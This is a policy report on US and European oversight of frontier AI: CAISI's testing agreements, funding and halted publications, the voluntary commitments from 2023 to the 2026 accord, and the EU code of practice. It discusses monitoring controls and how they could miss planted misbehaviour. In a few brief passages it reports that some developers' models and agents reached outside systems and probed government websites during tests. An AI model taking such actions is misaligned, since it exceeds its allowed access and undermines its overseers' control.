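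In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, argued that this turned a body for shared safety research into the industry's main point of contact with government. She also had concerns about the earlier institute. At its first public workshop in 2023, NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. She saw the change as an early sign that issues such as bias and discrimination would get less attention.

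The new mission was narrower, but it kept the tests that matter most for frontier safety, those for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, which AISI also studies. The greater problem was that Lutnick had given one small office two conflicting tasks: looking for dangers in American models and helping American companies avoid regulation abroad. A serious finding about an American model could strengthen the case for the foreign rules that CAISI was supposed to resist.

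A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan also gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The second renaming, to CAISSI, seems to have changed less. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from October 2026, described the same kind of testing as before.

### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. These non-binding memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to the companies' major models before and after public release. Its staff could evaluate the models' capabilities, look for safety risks and work on ways to reduce them. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with AISI, and the two published joint evaluations before the end of the year.

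In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, these cover evaluations before and after release, as well as related research. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, but the parties had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies.

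Microsoft gave the most detail about the work. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the company describes a joint effort to provoke unexpected behaviour, find routes to misuse and make such tests easier to repeat. Microsoft runs many tests itself, but Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said it wants to work with governments because testing for national security risks takes expertise that only bodies such as CAISI and AISI and their partner agencies have.

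Testers also want versions with reduced safeguards, but Axios and ITPro report no commitment from the five companies to provide them. The agreements allow this kind of testing, though a developer that has signed a non-binding memorandum can decide each time how much to hand over.

CAISI cannot delay or block a release, whatever its tests find. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. The government as a whole has more power, and in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from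 a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The officials with the authority to restrict the model could therefore decide without relying on the people in government who understood it.

### Money and leadership

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying over two years. Both accounts imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, although most of the leading developers are American.

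The centre's leadership was even less secure than its funding. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some anonymous officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The administration has not made its reasons public.

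Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. His departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head while keeping his main job, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

Burns's removal may have done lasting damage to recruitment. If someone can lose the job within a week because of a past employer, other candidates from that company have good reason to stay away, as do candidates from any company that might later fall out with the White House. The usual worry about such hires is instead that they will be too friendly to their former employers.

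### Why publication stopped

The first public sign of trouble came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed a web page announcing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while completing an executive order on advanced AI, which Trump signed on 2 June.

The halt to CAISI's reports followed within about a week. On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. This account also relies on anonymous sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but her published comments neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

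The order assigned the Treasury and security agencies, including the National Security Agency, to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Public reports by a civilian office could conflict with a classified process, for instance by revealing which attacks a model can carry out. The Journal's sources also described a struggle over control, with some officials thinking that Cairncross was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Both explanations are plausible, and secrecy would have been a useful argument for an official who wanted control of the testing.

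The need for secrecy can justify withholding some details, but not a general halt to publication. AISI regularly publishes how well models perform in simulated attacks while keeping its detailed methods private. The halt was meant to last only while the government implemented the order, yet five months later the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

Congress was asking about the halt by June, though the Associated Press dates the first questions to August. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses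 about insecure models.

On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, sent Lutnick a longer set of questions. He asked for the specific justification for each of the following:

- the departures of Burns and Fall
- the removal of documents about the testing agreements
- the block on model assessment reports.

In one of these questions, Khanna assumed that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, although elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether it would keep testing them for propaganda. He was concerned that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship and propaganda, even though the administration's plan called for testing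 for both. He wanted answers by 1 September.

Ten days earlier, five Senate Democrats had asked more broadly how the administration decides to restrict access to a model. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they asked for an unclassified reply and called for a testing process set out in law. They objected to secrecy about decisions rather than the secrecy about findings that concerned Budd and Khanna, but all of them wanted to know how the executive branch was using what it knew.

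### What CAISI still produced

The halt had at least one exception. Khanna cited a preliminary assessment that CAISI and AISI carried out in July 2026, published on NIST's website. The two bodies found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

This fits CAISI's earlier publications. The two evaluations Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, both covered DeepSeek models. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without an agreement, and publishing their faults doesn't embarrass any American company. As a result, the US government has given Americans more recent information about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models many of them use at work.

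The other notable product was DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the American company Scale AI published in October 2026. It was the first benchmark to come out of a joint research agreement that Scale signed with the institute in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as its subject. Its 600 questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Many older tests instead use requests that are plainly harmful.

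Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible danger. Answering can be reasonable, because many of the questions have legitimate uses. It is more worrying that Scale's researchers found no tendency for the models to refuse more often when a request carried high risk and little benefit, as a sensible chemist would.

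DualChem measures models' answers, so it cannot replace a human uplift study, but a government can run the benchmark on each new model and compare the results over time. Scale kept the data private because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill.

The project took about 20 months from agreement to publication, and a contractor, Scale, did much of the work. Scale builds testing systems for governments and companies, and one of its executives told FedScoop that it could easily produce more benchmarks of this kind. CAISI needs enough of its own experts to judge whether such work is good, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021. Because its budget is small, CAISI may come to depend on contractors for tests as well as on developers for models.

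### Why OpenAI wanted a stronger centre

In early June 2026, as the administration restricted CAISI, OpenAI published a policy paper asking the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Companies do not usually lobby for a larger budget for the people who look for faults in their products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies.

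This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Crampton's point about national security expertise applies to OpenAI too, but OpenAI was also choosing between possible overseers. Analysts told the Journal that the new order could let national security officials delay the release of models they judged risky. CAISI was a familiar civilian office with no power to delay releases.

OpenAI had shown a similar preference before. In August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the first agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". California's legislature was passing an AI safety bill with penalties that same week, and voluntary federal testing was easier for a developer to accept than a binding state law.

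OpenAI's proposal could be useful even though the company has an interest in the outcome. A better-funded CAISI could test more models, rely less on contractors and find more problems, including in OpenAI's own models. But the request does not show that OpenAI would accept a centre that could demand a model for testing or delay a launch. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by funding the centre with public money and giving it a right to publish that neither a developer nor the White House could suspend.

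### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

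Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also saw a shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection and civil rights aside. The report gave no example of an altered finding. But the White House had already removed a director and stopped reports while CAISI answered to the Commerce Department, so the centre's distance from the president had given it little protection. Answering directly to the White House might only make existing control more visible.

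Others hope that the new arrangement will give CAISI more weight and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister and AISI briefs him on risks, but AISI has still published results that developers did not welcome. An agency can therefore have access to a head of government and report openly, at least when that leader wants the findings made public. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter to him, while the White House told CAISI to stop publishing.

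By November the hoped-for benefits had not materialised. CAISI still had no permanent director, and its regular budget was a small fraction of AISI's. It was too early to judge the informal arrangement conclusively, but CAISI's funding depends mainly on Congress. In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules then allowed. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. White House support could help sponsors pass such bills, but a law that set out CAISI's duties would protect it better than the support of any president.

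Closeness has so far harmed CAISI more than it has helped. The damage inside the centre is harder to measure. In July Transformer reported that testing continued, that Christiano was still head of AI safety and that many people regarded the technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures, but did not say how many. If a government ignores its experts' findings or keeps them secret, it can lose the benefit of their expertise before they leave, and they have less reason to stay.

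The public can hardly tell how much expertise CAISI still has. American road safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but since June it has reported almost nothing about American models, and developers decide what to include in their own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have passed its findings on privately. Without its reports, outsiders can't tell which, or check whether developers fixed what the testers found.

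## Voluntary safety promises, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

CAISI's testing agreements have no legal force, and neither do the broader safety promises that developers have made in public since 2023. The White House obtained the first major set in July 2023. Britain and South Korea obtained another at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. Voluntary commitments suit a government that understands little about frontier models, because the developers decide how to fulfill them, but that government may be unable to tell whether the developers have done so.

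### What the companies promised

Seven companies were the first to make the 2023 commitments, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the White House fact sheet, lists eight promises. The companies promised to have insiders and independent experts test their systems before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

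Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action", and the companies meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a developer could release a slightly weaker one without breaking its promises.

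The Seoul commitments dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

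That last promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The companies could also change their approach to any of the commitments if they published their reasons.

In the 2026 accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised a system of internal supervision with four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, each company sets up controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) and keep the models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Microsoft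 and Amazon had made both earlier sets of promises but did not sign, although a photograph in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) shows Microsoft's chief executive at the ceremony.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 organisations, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and share information | Publish risk thresholds and stop if a model exceeds them | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight |
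| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though companies must explain any role outsiders have | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its own board |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No legal penalty, but the board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The accord is the only one of these agreements with regular checks, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The earlier commitments included sharing information with governments, but under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and companies do not promise to show them to officials. A company could therefore carry out the accord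 in full while the government learned almost nothing about its models.

The two administrations also differed on the purpose of these promises. Biden's officials presented theirs as a step towards regulation. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law eventually, but Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

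Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, so it could score zero either because it had broken a promise or because it had kept one without saying so.

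The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because one version gives the data company Palantir no marks and the other gives it full marks. Some secrecy about security is sensible, so companies may do more than this score suggests. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the 34% average on the reporting of flaws by outsiders, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws normally wants people to know about the rewards. Testing before release averaged only 35%. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates the industry's performance, since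 many companies earned the points by making no audio or image models.

All 16 companies described what their systems could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with a government, through their agreements with the American testing centre. More companies may have shared such information, because AISI was also testing models before release by then. Of all the promises, information sharing could have done the most to reduce governments' ignorance, but 14 of the 16 companies published nothing to show that they had kept it.

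The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The original seven signatories also did better than later ones. The researchers suspected that the original signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments, in which case signing required less change from them.

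Vague wording made the scoring harder. Companies had promised to "protect children", for example, without saying what that required. Meta earned the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. If two researchers with the same documents initially disagree about a quarter of the scores, an official with less time and knowledge will struggle to show that a company has broken a promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of success and require companies to report their progress.

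### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project (2025) reported in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. By that November, eight of the 20 eventual signatories still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories.

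A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The study graded written commitments rather than conduct, and its criteria are demanding for a young industry. But the industry's youth does not fully explain the low scores, because a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

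All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This weakens the central promise made in Seoul, because a company that has not clearly defined its threshold can deny that a model has crossed it, and an official who suspects otherwise has no definite standard to test the model against.

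The companies were also weak on internal supervision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The accord addresses this gap with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, so it does more than repeat the older promises.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, called the release "a troubling breach of trust". Volunteers from PauseAI UK, an activist group, had emailed their MPs asking them to sign the letter.

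Google had released the model on 25 March and offered it to all its free users within days. According to TIME, a Google executive said the safety report was missing because the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run safety tests. Google published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, which reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

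Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. It also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its public release.

The letter does not prove that Google broke its promise on testing. Under the Seoul text, a company must assess risks before deployment but need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had done its own tests in time, and the letter contains no evidence to the contrary. Giving AISI the model late did not break the promise either, although it meant AISI could not find a problem before the public started using the model.

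The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, if they did. Google left AISI out of its April document, did not answer an earlier press question about AISI's role, and confirmed that role only when the letter appeared, five months after the release. Google could claim to have complied, since the commitments set no deadline, but an explanation after five months of public use is little help to anyone deciding whether to trust the model. The "experimental" label is also a poor defence, because a model open to hundreds of millions of people has been deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

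The signatories asked Google to define deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. Meeting these requests would have made a future breach much easier to identify, since checking dates requires no knowledge of machine learning. AISI already knew when it had received the model, but the parliamentarians had to learn this from the press.

Google suffered bad publicity and disclosed a little more, but faced no penalty. Other developers' conduct had exposed similar weaknesses in the promises. By late August, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. A developer that decides which of its models count as frontier models also decides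 which models its promise covers.

### How competition weakens a promise

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

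A developer that cares about safety may set this condition because it wants everyone to stop together but has reason to refuse to stop alone. Suppose two developers are about to build equally dangerous models. If only one stops, it removes one source of danger but seriously harms itself by losing customers and researchers, while the other model still reaches the world. The less careful company may also end up in front. If both stop, the danger falls much further and neither loses ground to the other.

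But under this condition, the pledge lapses when competition is close, which is when a developer has most reason to cut corners. Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had a significant lead, and an outsider would need to know a lot about rivals' unreleased models to dispute its judgment. Rivals could use the same argument. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which lets standards fall across the industry as each company points to the others. They had also found that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification. Anthropic had received the highest score in their study before it loosened its pledge.

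The change does not clearly break the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop a model above a company's thresholds makes no exception for close races, but signatories can revise how they meet any of the commitments if they publicly explain why. Anthropic at least changed its pledge openly. A government can plan for a company that will not pause alone if it knows this in advance, but a pledge the company secretly expects to break would mislead the government.

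Competition affects the less demanding promises less. Publishing a test result on time or naming an outside evaluator burdens a developer far less than stopping a training run. Several companies missed even those promises in 2025, so rivalry only partly explains why companies break them.

### Developers ask for rules

By September 2026 some developers were asking for limits that would bind their competitors as well. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation.

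Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded and suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

There are good reasons to suspect that the developers' requests for regulation were self-interested. A leading developer can benefit from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind, and compulsory rules burden a small company more than one with hundreds of lawyers and safety staff. National rules might also displace stricter state laws, and OpenAI had shown in 2024 that it preferred national testing. Supporting regulation may also have helped Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI repair their reputations, since all three had disclosed shortly before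 the requests that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

The requests could be both self-interested and sincere. Anthropic's February revision and Amodei's September essay are consistent if the company believed that a pause would work only if others joined it. OpenAI had also accepted some delay when it paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents had probed government websites. That pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a company might also pause to avoid legal trouble or another embarrassing incident.

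A fairer test of sincerity is whether developers support a specific law that would work against their interests, such as one that lets officials inspect a model the developer would rather keep private or delay a profitable release. A company that supports regulation in general can still oppose every actual bill.

Within three weeks of these appeals, Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord that created no legal duties. The companies may have seen it as the best agreement available, but it also gave the administration an answer to calls for a law. In an Associated Press story carried by KQED, the reporter found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted with the White House's approach, and judged that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

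A government can act without first determining a developer's motives. It can accept the developer's proposal for outside evaluators and choose the evaluators itself. To do so, it needs to understand enough to recognise where the proposal leaves out something important.

### What it would take to check the accord

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), by 31 December each company should have formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also have announced how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee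 meet by the same date to review their compliance, which is a softer promise than the others.

Anyone can check that an internal team exists by asking for its members' names and terms of reference, but it is harder to tell whether the team has any influence. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams, and asked whether a company gave its team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met their standard. To judge a team's influence under the accord, an official would need to know which models the company runs internally, whether the team can see what those models are doing, and who can overrule the team when it wants to stop a training run.

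An official can confirm from a signed contract that a company has hired an auditor, but to judge the audit, the official would need to know enough about testing to ask whether the auditor had a helpful-only version of the model, enough computing power and records of the model's actions. The auditor's independence also matters, since the company chooses and pays it. If the auditor cannot publish its findings or take them to the government, officials may never hear about serious problems it finds.

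The announcement about controls will be public, but a description of monitoring does not show that it works. An official should ask how much of the models' activity the company monitors, how quickly someone responds to an alarm, and how often the monitoring misses bad behaviour that testers have planted. These questions require some knowledge of computer security as well as AI.

Minimum standards are difficult to judge because a company can meet almost any standard by setting it low enough. A promise to investigate "serious" unauthorised access, for instance, means little until the company defines "serious". An official would need to translate each standard into something measurable, compare it with those of the other five signatories, and know enough about current attacks to tell whether it offers real protection. The weak thresholds in the Seoul frameworks suggest that officials will need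 the most expertise to judge these standards.

The board committee's meeting is the easiest milestone to confirm, because an official can check the minutes and attendance list. An official with ordinary experience of company law could also check whether the members have financial ties to the company. It takes more knowledge to tell whether the members received the worst test results or only a reassuring summary, and whether they understood what they received well enough to question the engineers.

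Officials therefore need very little technical understanding to check whether the companies have met these dates. To judge whether the controls make a model safer, they need specialists like those at AISI and CAISI, as well as access to the model and the auditor's findings. The milestones the White House announced include no inspection by CAISI, so the companies could meet every date without a government expert examining any of the controls.

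## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, which has been able to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information that AISI and CAISI can only request. Enforcement began only four months ago, but it gives some evidence on whether legal power brings a government better information.

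### A bill drafted before ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few practices, putting strict duties on risky uses such as screening job applicants, and leaving most other software alone. A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a letter, screen applicants or look for software flaws. The draft had no rules for such models. A company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have borne most of the duties, even though it had little means of checking how the developer had trained the model.

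The EU's national governments had been discussing general-purpose models since late 2021, but ChatGPT changed the result. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, their ministers agreed on a text that covered these models but left the Commission to work out the actual duties later. By June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its own version, ChatGPT was famous, and members added specific duties for developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn and wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators settled on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

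Legislators took about a year to respond to ChatGPT, which is quick for a law covering 27 countries. They were this fast partly because they postponed the hard technical questions. The duties began in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. Even at METR's slower rate for the whole period since 2019, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled six or seven times in those 44 months.

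### What the computing threshold measures

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm, must also notify the AI Office, evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office suggests counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>25</sup>.

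A developer can estimate in advance on which side of the line a model will fall. For an ordinary language model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) and each token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

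which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total rises to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the developer has to notify the Commission. The larger model is probably not much more dangerous than the smaller one.

The threshold suits a regulator that cannot yet test models well. It is a single number that developers know before they build a model, and applying it does not require agreement on how to measure danger. But computing power is only loosely related to risk. As training methods improve, a later model can match an older one with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A specialised biology model could be dangerous after far less training. The threshold also does not count the computing a model uses while working on a task, although AISI found that increasing this amount changed what agents could do. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the threshold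 without being near the frontier.

Legislators foresaw some of this and let the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no such risk. However, officials need to understand a model well to make or judge these exceptions, so the threshold only delays the need for expertise.

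### How outside experts wrote the code of practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms. The Commission had 13 independent experts draft a code of practice to specify what developers should do, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had once been the British science department's only frontier AI researcher. Another was Anka Reuel, whose 2024 study had warned that industry experts might write their own employers' obligations.

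The experts chaired four working groups. About a thousand people took part, from developers, universities, campaign groups and organisations that represent authors and artists. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, collected comments, and repeated the process with drafts in December and March 2025. They missed the planned publication date of 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The final code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

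The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework for managing those risks, test each model against it and send the AI Office a report on the results around the time of release. These reports would regularly give officials information that the 2023 White House commitments mostly did not produce.

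Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show compliance by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. A company that does not sign can still comply, but it has to persuade officials that its own methods meet the legal standard.

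### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole code. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, while the Commission's updated list has 21 and lists xAI separately. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the AI Act.

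xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but according to Outlook Business (2025) it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. This partial signature is a small point in favour of the safety chapter, because a company willing to reject the other two evidently found its demands tolerable. A critic could reply that tolerable demands are exactly what a developer would have lobbied for.

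### Whether developers diluted the code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, made that criticism in April 2025. They objected that the chairs had held separate workshops with model developers, while most of the thousand participants could do little more than submit comments. When the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described it in terms that did little to answer the criticism. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that she called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

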